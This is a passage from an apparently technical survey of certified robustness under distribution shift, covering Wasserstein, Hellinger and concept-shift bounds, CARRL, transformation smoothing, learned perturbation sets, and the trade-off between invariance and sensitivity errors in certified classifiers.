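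For probability distributions, the pairing may split an input's probability among several partners. Such a pairing is called a *coupling*: a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x on its own follows the training distribution D and x′ on its own follows the deployment distribution D′. In symbols,

W(D, D′) = the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of d(x, x′)

where d is the chosen distance between inputs. A Wasserstein distance of 0.05 can mean that every input moved by 0.05, or that one in twenty moved by 1 while the rest stayed put.

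*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) builds certificates on this distance, using a method similar to policy smoothing. The system adds random noise to each input once and passes the noisy copy to an ordinary classifier. The proof has three steps.

1. Take one pair of inputs a distance d apart. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noisy copies of one input overlap with those of the other, except for a share of 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.
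2. Whatever the classifier does, its accuracy on the two sets of noisy copies can differ by at most that share.
3. Average over all pairs in the cheapest coupling. Each additional unit of distance adds less to the share than the one before, so an uneven shift does no more damage, under this bound, than an even shift with the same average.

For a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, this gives

deployment accuracy ≥ original accuracy − (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1)

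With σ = 0.5 and an original accuracy of 90%, accuracy remains at least 80% under a shift of 0.125 and at least 52% under a shift of 0.5. The calculation needs only one noisy copy per input, and 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The guarantee covers average accuracy, not any individual answer.

The definition of distance here includes the requirement that the right response stay the same. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two labelled inputs to infinity if the labels differ, so any coupling that sometimes pairs a cat with a dog has an infinite average distance. This excludes changes in class proportions as well as changes in meaning. If half the training pictures and 60% of the deployment pictures show cats, and the rest show dogs, some deployment cats must be paired with training dogs, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite even though every picture is still correctly labelled.

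The method also allows distances suited to a particular kind of change. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by powers of two and rescale the result. The distance between two pictures is the length of the shortest vector of exponents that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. Doubling the red and halving the green uses exponents of 1, −1 and 0, a distance of about 1.4, although many pixels change by far more than the usual pixel radii allow.

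For some shifts, the radius can be unlimited. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the system first rotates the hue by a random angle drawn from the full circle, the noisy copies of the original and shifted pictures have the same distribution, however large the shift. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% for a hue shift of any size. A similar method, which keeps one colour channel at random, gave 87.1% for colour shifts. These certificates don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance, but they do require knowing its kind, because a method built for hue rotations doesn't cover changes such as a raindrop on the lens. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such fixed distances may not suit subtler shifts, and they name weather, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases for future work.

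*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the work, points out that using the certificate does not require computing the Wasserstein distance. The user supplies a value of ε, and the guarantee covers every distribution within that distance, but the user still needs grounds for choosing the value. The researchers had such grounds in their experiments because they created the shifts themselves and could calculate or measure their size. The owners of the parcel machine have no comparable basis for choosing ε before the dust arrives.

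Another way to compare distributions is by how often each input occurs with each response, rather than by how far the inputs have moved. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The paper's certificate treats the model as a black box, and was applied to large image classifiers and to language classifiers such as BERT. It also covers changed labels and new classes if they are rare enough.

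One of their tests shows how much such a guarantee is worth. They coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red in training, then swapped the colours for testing. A classifier that had to tell the two groups apart learned to go by colour, which gave perfect results in training and failed after the swap. Suppose a share s of the deployment digits have swapped colours. The Hellinger distance is then ρ = √(1 − √(1 − s)), and for a classifier with no training errors the bound on the deployment error is

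ρ²(2 − ρ²) = s

If 10% of the digits have swapped colours, the certificate guarantees an error of at most 10%, and if all of them do, at most 100%. No tighter bound is possible for that classifier, because it gets the swapped digits wrong. But the certificate guarantees only that errors will be no more common than unfamiliar inputs. Weber and colleagues note that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data is still largely an open problem, so this radius too is hard to know in advance.

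### Adding a term for changed responses

*Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift* notes that in practice the inputs and the right responses often shift together. Chen and Xia's *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives a bound for this case, with a separate term for each kind of shift:

deployment error ≤ training error + L₁ × S_cov + L₂ × S_con

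- The two errors are averages of a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right response.
- S_cov is the covariate shift, measured as the Wasserstein distance between training inputs and deployment inputs. (A small extra term in the cost makes the cheapest coupling unique.)
- S_con is the concept shift, measured as the average distance between the right responses of the two inputs in each pair, using the coupling that was cheapest for the inputs.
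- L₁ is a *Lipschitz factor*, a limit on how fast something can change. It is the product of two such limits: how fast the model's output changes as the input moves, and how fast the loss changes as the output moves.
- L₂ limits how fast the loss changes as the right response moves.

Take a model with a training error of 0.02, a covariate shift of 0.05, L₁ = 2 and L₂ = 1, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. If paired inputs always have the same right response, the bound is

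0.02 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0 = 0.12

If the right responses differ by 0.6 on average, it is

0.02 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.72

If we replace the model with a smoother one, whose output changes half as fast, and its training error is no higher, the bounds fall to 0.07 and 0.67. Smoothness shrinks only the middle term. This limits what robust training can achieve, because making outputs less sensitive to small input changes does not address a change in the right answers.

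The older measure of concept shift compared the right response to each deployment input x under the training rule with the right response to the same x under the deployment rule. This fails for inputs that never occurred in training, such as the cartoon cats in the earlier example, because the choice of a training rule for them is arbitrary. Chen and Xia's proof shows that if 30% of deployment inputs are of a new kind and responses lie between 0 and 1, this choice can change the measured shift by as much as 0.3.

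The coupling avoids this problem because it compares the training response at a training input with the deployment response at the paired deployment input, and both responses exist. When the two input distributions are identical and the cost omits the extra term, every input pairs with itself and the new measure gives the same value as the old one.

The new measure can also be above zero when the labeling rule hasn't changed, which the name "concept shift" tends to hide. Suppose the warehouse always sends parcels over 5 kg down the heavy chute and the rest down the light one. Two training parcels weigh 4.0 and 4.8 kg, and two deployment parcels weigh 4.5 and 5.3 kg. The coupling with the smallest average weight difference pairs 4.0 with 4.5 and 4.8 with 5.3, a difference of 0.5 kg in each pair. Both parcels in the first pair go down the light chute. In the second pair, the training parcel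 goes down the light chute and the deployment parcel goes down the heavy one. If a different chute counts as a distance of 1, the concept shift is the average over the two pairs, 0.5, while the older measure, given the full rule, would be zero.

That is the right result for judging a bounded perturbation, because a certificate that the machine treats 5.3 kg like 4.8 kg would guarantee a mistake even if nobody had changed the rule. The third condition therefore requires paired inputs to have the same correct response, which is stricter than requiring the rule to stay the same.

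Chen and Xia applied the bound to a public contest run with the enzyme company Novozymes. The data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, and the task was to predict a temperature that indicates how stable a mutated enzyme is, for families not in the training data. Thousands of participants struggled with this task. Chen and Xia trained a small network on the 60 families that were easiest to fit and computed the bound for each of the other 120. The bounds were generally just above the measured errors, and the concept term was large. They conclude that this term drove the failures. In other words, similar inputs from different families had different stabilities, so a smoother network would not have solved the problem.

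For pictures, they measured the shifts between representations (the lists of numbers a network computes just before its final layer), partly because Lipschitz factors for large networks are hard to obtain. On a version of the coloured digits, the bound followed the measured error closely. Two training methods that bring the representations of different settings closer lowered both the bound and the error. On PACS, a set of about 10,000 pictures of objects in several visual styles, the bound rose and fell with the error but was much looser.

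The bounds in such results are often loose. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that bounds based on the distance between training and deployment rarely guarantee high accuracy in deployment. A guarantee that the error is at most 0.72 helps little in deciding whether to deploy.

The enzyme bounds also depend on information that a developer would not normally have before deployment. Chen and Xia need deployment inputs and the correct responses to them to estimate the concept shift. They could use this data to explain why a network had failed on a family of enzymes, but a developer who wanted the guarantee beforehand would have to assume a limit on the concept shift. Unlabelled deployment inputs cannot establish that limit, as the example of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels showed.

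## Sensor noise, weather and mechanical wear

Sensor noise comes closest to meeting all five conditions. If a distance sensor reads up to 5 centimetres too high or too low, the robot's surroundings haven't changed, so the right action hasn't either, and the data sheet often lists the size of the error in advance. Mechanical wear, however, changes what the robot's actions do, and weather can change every pixel of a camera image by a large amount. Both can still fit a bound, but it has to be on something other than pixels or sensor readings.

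### Noise from a sensor of known quality

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method that uses the known size of a sensor's error to choose safer actions. CARRL starts from an agent that, like those in CROP, takes the action with the highest estimated future return. It uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each action's estimated return across all true states consistent with the sensor reading, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

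Suppose a robot approaches a pedestrian, and its network gives these estimates:

| Action | At the reading | Lowest in range | Highest in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

An ordinary agent goes straight, but CARRL turns because going straight could end in a collision if the pedestrian is slightly closer than the sensor indicates. CARRL also certifies that turning is at most 0.45 worse than the best action, since no action is worth more than 0.95 at the true state and turning is worth at least 0.5. These values are the network's estimates, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has made them correct. If the network overrates turning everywhere, the certificate contains the same error.

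In the collision-avoidance experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. It travelled at 1 metre per second and could change its heading by up to 30 degrees either way. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. The researchers perturbed only the other agent's measured position, using attacks of up to 0.23 in each coordinate or random noise of up to 0.5. The unprotected agent collided more often as the perturbations grew. With CARRL, raising the assumed error reduced collisions, and the average reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1. Above about 0.2 the reward fell sharply, and at 2.0 the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that a very cautious vehicle ends up in positions that were rare in training, where the network's estimates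 are poor.

The second experiment used Cartpole, with one point for each step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200.

| Perturbation of all four readings | Assumed error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Attack of up to 0.075 | 0 | 105 |
| Attack of up to 0.075 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Random noise of up to 0.5 | 0 | 145 |

Random noise did less damage than an attack less than a sixth of its size, so an agent with a worst-case guarantee has to be more cautious than ordinary noise requires. Under random noise, the agent earned the most reward when it assumed an error smaller than the noise. But an agent tuned this way loses the guarantee, because the true state can lie outside the range it considers.

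Many sensors have Gaussian errors, which have no upper limit, so full coverage would need an infinite radius. Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which covers any single reading with about 95% probability. But Cartpole has four readings at each of 200 steps, and if their errors are independent, some of the 800 will almost certainly fall outside that radius. Covering all 800 with 95% probability takes a radius of about four standard deviations. Longer tasks need an even wider radius, which makes the agent more cautious.

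### Friction, wear and the worst machine in a set

A worn tyre leaves the readings correct but changes the result of braking. Researchers describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities P that an action leads from one state to another. A *robust Markov decision process* has a set U of possible P instead of a single one, and scores a policy π by its worst case:

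worst-case return of π = the minimum, over all P in U, of the expected return of π under P

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 3 metres per second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. One policy starts braking 0.8 metres before the shelf and another starts 1.2 metres before it.

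| Grip μ | Stopping distance | Brakes at 0.8 m | Brakes at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, new tyres | 0.66 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 0.4, worn tyres | 1.15 m | hits the shelf | stops in time |
| 0.2, oil on the floor | 2.29 m | hits the shelf | hits the shelf |

On new tyres the late-braking policy earns more because it saves time on every trip. If U contains every grip from 0.4 to 0.7, the early-braking policy has the better worst case. The owners can make the lower limit of 0.4 realistic by replacing the tyres before wear reduces grip below it, so they know the radius before deployment. Neither policy has a guarantee on spilled oil, which is outside U and which a maintenance schedule doesn't prevent.

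The usual way to compute the worst case is to work backwards from the end of the task, using the least favourable member of U for each state and action. This makes the problem tractable, but it lets the friction change at every step. Suppose the robot must push a box across the floor and then stop. The worst case then combines high friction during the push, which slows the robot, with low friction during the stop, which makes stopping harder, although a real floor might have the same friction throughout. The result is still a valid lower bound on the return, but it can be much lower than any return the robot would get.

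Other researchers vary the dynamics without proving anything. Everett and colleagues survey earlier work in which some researchers changed the friction or centre of gravity of simulated robots between episodes, and others pushed the robots with extra forces while they moved. Everett and colleagues warn that a policy trained for the worst case of an uncertain environment can still fail when an attacker designs its observations.

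### Measuring weather and light by their causes

In a third experiment, on Pong, Everett and colleagues let an attacker draw the ball up to seven pixels too low. The pixels at the ball's old and new positions change greatly, so a small pixel radius would not cover this attack. But the attacker has only eight choices, from zero to seven pixels, so CARRL can check each one. The reward was highest when the displacement CARRL allowed for was about equal to the real one.

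Changes in lighting and focus have the same structure. Adding 0.4 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture can be described by a single number, the increase in brightness, but it is an L2 change of about 155, hundreds of times the smoothing radius of 0.64 in the earlier example.

In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) certify classifiers over such parameters. They write φ(x, α) for the picture x after a transformation of size α, such as a rotation by α degrees, and prove that the label stays the same for every α in a stated range. They use randomized smoothing, with random transformations in place of pixel noise. To certify against brightness changes, for example, they classify many copies of the picture at random brightness levels and take a vote.

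This works directly when two transformations in a row are equivalent to one larger transformation of the same kind. Adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to the brightness is the same as adding 0.3, so a change in the light only moves the centre of the random brightness levels, and the one-dimensional smoothing argument applies.

Rotation is harder because rotated pixels fall between grid points, so software has to interpolate their values. Two rotations by 10 degrees therefore give a slightly different picture from one by 20. Li and colleagues rotate the picture to several hundred closely spaced angles and certify each result against small L2 changes. They then prove that the picture at any angle in between is within the certified L2 distance of one of these results.

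They tested 500 pictures from ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. An undefended classifier labelled 74.4% of them correctly when nobody altered them.

| Transformation | Certified accuracy | Same classifier, unaltered pictures | Undefended classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
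| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Certifying against brightness changes lowers ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points, and certifying against rotation lowers it by 28. An owner who expects only rotation might reasonably prefer the undefended classifier, which got 37.0% right under the attacks the researchers tried, although a better attack could lower that figure.

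Fog and snow are not combinations of these transformations, so the certificates do not cover them. Li and colleagues tested their classifier, without a guarantee, on pictures with about 20 kinds of simulated damage, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. It classified 21.9% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 18.3% for an undefended classifier and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that mixes random alterations into the training pictures. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, it did best of the three, with 67.4% correct.

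### Learning the set from examples

Nobody has a simple formula for how snow changes a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a second network on pairs of pictures, such as the same room under two lamps. This network, the generator, takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a version of x under other conditions. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from a limited range of z:

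S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The radius ε limits z instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter learned such a set for lighting from photographs of real scenes, then used it to train and certify a network that labels the parts of a picture.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues connect the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network with input z. They use the first 100 pictures that each classifier labels correctly and allow 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many proofs succeeded.

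| Pictures and shift | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |

These radii are measured in standard deviations of the generator's distribution of z for the picture. If z consists of two numbers, a circle of radius 0.5 contains only about 12% of the versions that the generator would produce at random, and a circle containing 95% of them needs a radius of about 2.4. Most of the fog that the generator learned to produce would therefore fall outside even the largest set in the table.

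Accuracy on generated images did not determine how many proofs succeeded. Wu and colleagues compared two methods of training a digit classifier without information about the slant. Both gave about 79% accuracy on slanted digits from the generator, but at radius 0.1 the verifier certified 73.8% of the digits for one and 37.0% for the other. A third method, which adds generated images to the training data, gave 96.5% accuracy, with 86.6% of the digits certified.

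That third method comes from Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, who also tested whether a generator trained only on mild weather helps in severe weather. They trained the generator on pictures of street signs at levels 0 and 2 on a scale from 0 (clear) to 5 (most severe). Classifiers trained with it labelled 70.7% of signs correctly in level-5 snow and 70.1% in level-5 haze, compared with 60.9% and 47.5% after ordinary training on labelled pictures from levels 0 and 2. These test results are encouraging, but a certificate for the generator's set would not have covered level 5 unless the generator could produce such pictures.

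As with the slanted digits in VNN-COMP, these certificates cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and only evidence about real weather can show that the real pictures are among them. Wong and Kolter prove that a generator with a low enough training loss can come close to the altered pictures in its training pairs, and they measure how close it comes on other pairs. But a classifier may still change its answer on a picture that is close to the set but outside it. Even if 300 new pairs of clear and foggy pictures all fell inside the set, this would show with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of such pairs fall outside, and it would show nothing about smoke from a forest fire. Robey and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees that a learned model matches natural conditions. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect the generated pictures, and *Algorithms for Adversarially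 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this recommendation.

### Whether artificial tests predict natural shifts

If robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones, it would matter less whether the perturbation set contained the real shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, using 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unmodified pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a newly collected reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

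More accurate classifiers also do better on shifted pictures, so the study separates robustness from general accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the shifted pictures from accuracy on the standard ones. A classifier's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

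For example, if a classifier scores 75% on shifted pictures and the curve predicts 70%, its effective robustness is 5 points.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Small changes between neighbouring video frames are the natural shift most like a bounded perturbation, and adversarially trained classifiers did show effective robustness to them, by 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. But their accuracy was usually so low to begin with that ordinary classifiers still got more of the frames right. The results also varied with the kind of natural shift. One adversarially trained classifier had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on paintings,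 sculptures and other renditions of objects.

A later study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared performance on 15 artificial corruptions with performance on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow, and found a correlation of 0.76. For individual conditions the correlation varied widely:

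| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Unlike Taori and colleagues, Agnihotri and colleagues do not subtract the effect of general accuracy, so a network that is better at everything raises their correlation. Their result supports using artificial corruptions to choose among existing networks. It does not show that making a network more robust to artificial fog will help it in real fog, which is closer to the question Taori and colleagues asked.

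Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) audited models that learn from pictures and text together. A version of CLIP built for robustness scored only 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. Another model, SigLIP2, was more robust in nearly all the tests, which the audit tentatively attributes to more varied training data. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model to new pictures as they arrive. The method improved results on artificial corruptions and on four natural variants of ImageNet, where it beat the best earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Some methods thus help with both kinds of shift, but a certificate for a set of artificial perturbations is still weak evidence about a natural shift outside that set.

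### Dead sensors and unmeasured noise

A certificate can be of little use against a dead sensor even when the sensor's error is bounded. Suppose the angle sensor in Cartpole sticks at zero. The task ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, so the reading is never wrong by more than 12 degrees, and CARRL could use this as the radius. But the sensor now reads zero whether the pole leans left or right, and the two cases need opposite pushes. If the other readings are also the same, no rule that uses only the current readings can be correct in both cases. The certificate would still be valid, but it would allow a large loss.

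Spare sensors can restore the missing information. If three thermometers measure the same temperature and the controller uses the middle reading, one failed thermometer cannot move the result outside the range of the two working ones. The perturbation set then allows any one of the three readings to take any value, which is a limit on the L0 distance. The guarantee requires this limit on how many sensors fail, but no limit on how large the failed sensor's error is.

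Noise of unknown severity poses a different problem, because the right action may be clear when the right radius is not. In the collision-avoidance results, too small a radius leads to collisions, and too large a one keeps the vehicle from its goal. Testing several classifiers and deploying the most robust one still requires guessing the severity, because the ranking can change as the shift gets stronger. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually varies the strength of shifts such as snow and cartoon style, found such changes for some shifts.

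Everett and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust how much error it assumes during operation. It would need a reference to measure the noise against. For example, a delivery robot could photograph a printed card of known colours each morning and compare the picture with a stored one. This would estimate how much dust is on the lens when the robot leaves the depot, but not how much mud it picks up on the way.

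## Changed meaning: when the right response moves

Sensor noise doesn't change the right response, but some other shifts do. A small edit to the input can be enough, such as changing a few pixels to turn a 3 into a 5 or inserting "not" into an instruction. The right response can also change while the input stays the same, because someone has changed a rule.

### The same input under a new rule

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers. One of them writes, "I bought a kettle three weeks ago. Can I return it?" The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the right answer is yes. In January the shop cuts the period to 14 days, so when another customer sends the same message, the right answer is no.

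The two messages are the same input, so the distance between them is zero under any metric, and every perturbation set around the first contains the second, whatever its radius. If the distance also includes the right responses, as it does for Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, the shift becomes infinitely large and no finite radius covers it. In Chen and Xia's error bound, the whole shift falls in the concept-shift term, which a smoother model does not reduce.

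A better model would not help either. If the model answers yes to this message with probability p, it is right with probability p before the change and 1 − p after it. More training data from December can change p, but the two probabilities still add up to 1, so a model that always answered this message correctly in December will always get it wrong in January.

The model can be right both times only if it receives more information. For example, the shop could put its current returns policy in front of every message, or staff could correct the model's answers and leave the corrections in its input. With the policy included, the December and January inputs differ by one word ("within 30 days" becomes "within 14 days"), and the model can answer yes in December and no in January.

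The shop now has the other problem, where a small edit should change the answer. A certificate that the answer stays the same under any one-word edit would guarantee a mistake on either the original or the edited input. The developers want the answer to stay the same when "kettle" is misspelled, but not when the number of days changes. Even if they held the policy fixed and let only the customer's wording vary, changing "three weeks" to "one week" should turn a no into a yes.

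### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two ways a classifier can go wrong when someone alters an input it had classified correctly. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for x and O(x) the right label, which in practice means the one people would give. If x* is the altered input, then

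- a *sensitivity error* occurs when the right label stays the same but the classifier's label changes: O(x*) = O(x) and f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an *invariance error* occurs when the right label changes but the classifier's label stays the same: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and f(x*) = f(x).

An invariance certificate rules out sensitivity errors within its radius. But if the perturbation set contains an input whose correct label is different, the same certificate guarantees an invariance error there. As an extreme case, a classifier that labels every image 7 has a certificate of unlimited radius because its label never changes, so it still outputs 7 after someone turns a 7 into a 4.

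A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most pixels in the standard images of handwritten digits are nearly black or white, so small changes disappear in the rounding and the classifier is very robust in L∞ distance. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.49, the rounding removes those too, and the network receives the original 1 even though people see a 4.

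Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed a task in which the two errors affect different inputs. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must determine which sphere the point is on. It computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on random points is still nearly 100%.

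An attacker can exploit the ignored coordinates in two ways. The first is to move a point outwards along them, from the inner sphere to the outer one. The classifier still outputs "inner", which is an invariance error. The second is to move a point along the surface of the outer sphere so that the ignored coordinates grow and the others shrink. The correct answer is still "outer", but the classifier's output eventually changes to "inner", which is a sensitivity error. A test for sensitivity errors alone would find no errors on the inner sphere.

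### A certified classifier and forty human judges

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used an automated method to look for invariance errors inside the radius of an existing certificate. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST because this was the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness at large radii.

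1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and the training images of other digits.
2. Shift, rotate, shear and resize the training images within limits that should not change which digit they show, and pick one that closely matches the 8.
3. Alter the 8 to resemble the match. Under an L∞ limit, this means blending the two images without changing any pixel by more than ε. Under L0, it means copying only those groups of pixels that are needed to make the new digit.

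One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| Limit on the change | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

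The automated L0 method succeeded on 55% of images, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. The judges were reliable on ordinary digits. They all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their 100 automatically altered images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time. But its labels matched the human judges' on only 63% of the images (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images they matched on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The classifier kept the original label, as it was certified to do, so it was wrong about as often as the judges chose a new one.

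The proof is mathematically correct, and Tramèr and colleagues do not dispute it. The mistake is the assumption that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another. That radius exceeds the limit of 0.369 that follows from Yang and colleagues' measurements. A radius of 0.3 is below the limit, yet people relabelled about a quarter of the images altered by 0.3, which confirms that the gaps between images in a collection are not safe distances.

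The images were made to defeat the classifier, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often it would fail in use. Ordinary classifiers make invariance errors too. On the successfully altered images at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. These percentages come from a small number of images, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one, under both L∞ and L0 limits.

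### Why no single radius is right

For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that changes its correct label. A certificate with a radius above ε*(x) covers at least one input for which the certified label is wrong. A radius below ε*(x) avoids this but may leave out many harmless changes. For example, moving a white 3 two pixels to the left turns some black pixels white. This is an L∞ change of nearly 1, but the digit is still a 3. Any radius large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes images that people would read as other digits.

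Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. They then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. A classifier certified to keep its label under every change of that size would have to give the pineapple photograph the same label as the goldfinch photograph.

Replacing the distance measure with one that fits the right labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the right labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. They prove that such a distance can be used to construct a perfect classifier, and vice versa.

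- Given an aligned distance, store one correctly labelled example of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest one has the right label, so ten stored images are enough for a perfect classifier.
- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

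Developers who had an aligned distance would therefore have little need for a robustness certificate, because they could already classify every image correctly. But the result concerns distances that work for all inputs, and does not rule out useful distances for one kind of change. Rotation angle, which Li, Weber and colleagues use in their certificates, is a sensible measure for a tilted camera. The largest angle allowed must still depend on the task, since a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

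### How excessive invariance passes ordinary tests

Tramèr and colleagues explain why a classifier that ignores meaningful changes may still do well on ordinary test images. The MNIST images are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so the ambiguous or unusual digits that would expose the error are missing from both the training and the test set. Cleaning can also make irrelevant features look informative. The number of bright pixels should have very little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good predictor, and it remains one under L∞ changes of 0.4.

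A simplified version of their mathematical model has two features. The first, x₁, is either +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the right label by definition. The second, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the cleaned data its sign matches the label 99% of the time. We can compare a classifier that reads only x₁ with one that reads only x₂ when an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99.

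| Classifier | Accuracy on cleaned data | Certified accuracy at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads x₁ | 100% | 0% |
| Reads x₂ | 99% | 99% |

The attacker can flip the sign of x₁, which changes the right label, so the first classifier is correct to change its answer. This still counts as a failure under certified accuracy, which compares every answer with the original label. The second classifier keeps its answer and gets full credit. At this radius, a developer choosing by certified accuracy would pick the classifier that uses the wrong feature.

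Training on more varied data reduces the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered images, but the classifiers trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Whether a smaller radius is enough

One reply is that 0.4 was too large, and that certificates should use only radii at which the right label cannot change. This works for the certificate itself. A guarantee that stops at 0.1 does not cover an image altered by 0.3, and the experiments contain no example of a digit changing identity within 0.1.

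The classifier may still be too invariant beyond the certified radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against L∞ attacks of increasing size and tested them on the images that people had relabelled. Networks trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often, and even those trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The excessive invariance also extended much further beyond the training radius than the robustness did. A network trained for radius 0.3 kept the correct label on 92% of digits under attacks of that size, but on only 7% under attacks of 0.4. A network trained for 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing alterations of 0.3 and above.

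For photographs, the standard radii seem to be smaller than the changes that mislead people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the common radius of 8/255, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. They warn that defences aimed at 32/255 may already be too invariant, and expect the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity to become visible on harder image tasks once researchers can train strongly robust models for them.

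Text has no such margin because edit distance comes in whole numbers, and the smallest radius that allows any insertion also allows inserting "not". A developer can limit the perturbation set to misspellings or approved synonyms, but then someone has to check that each permitted change preserves the meaning.

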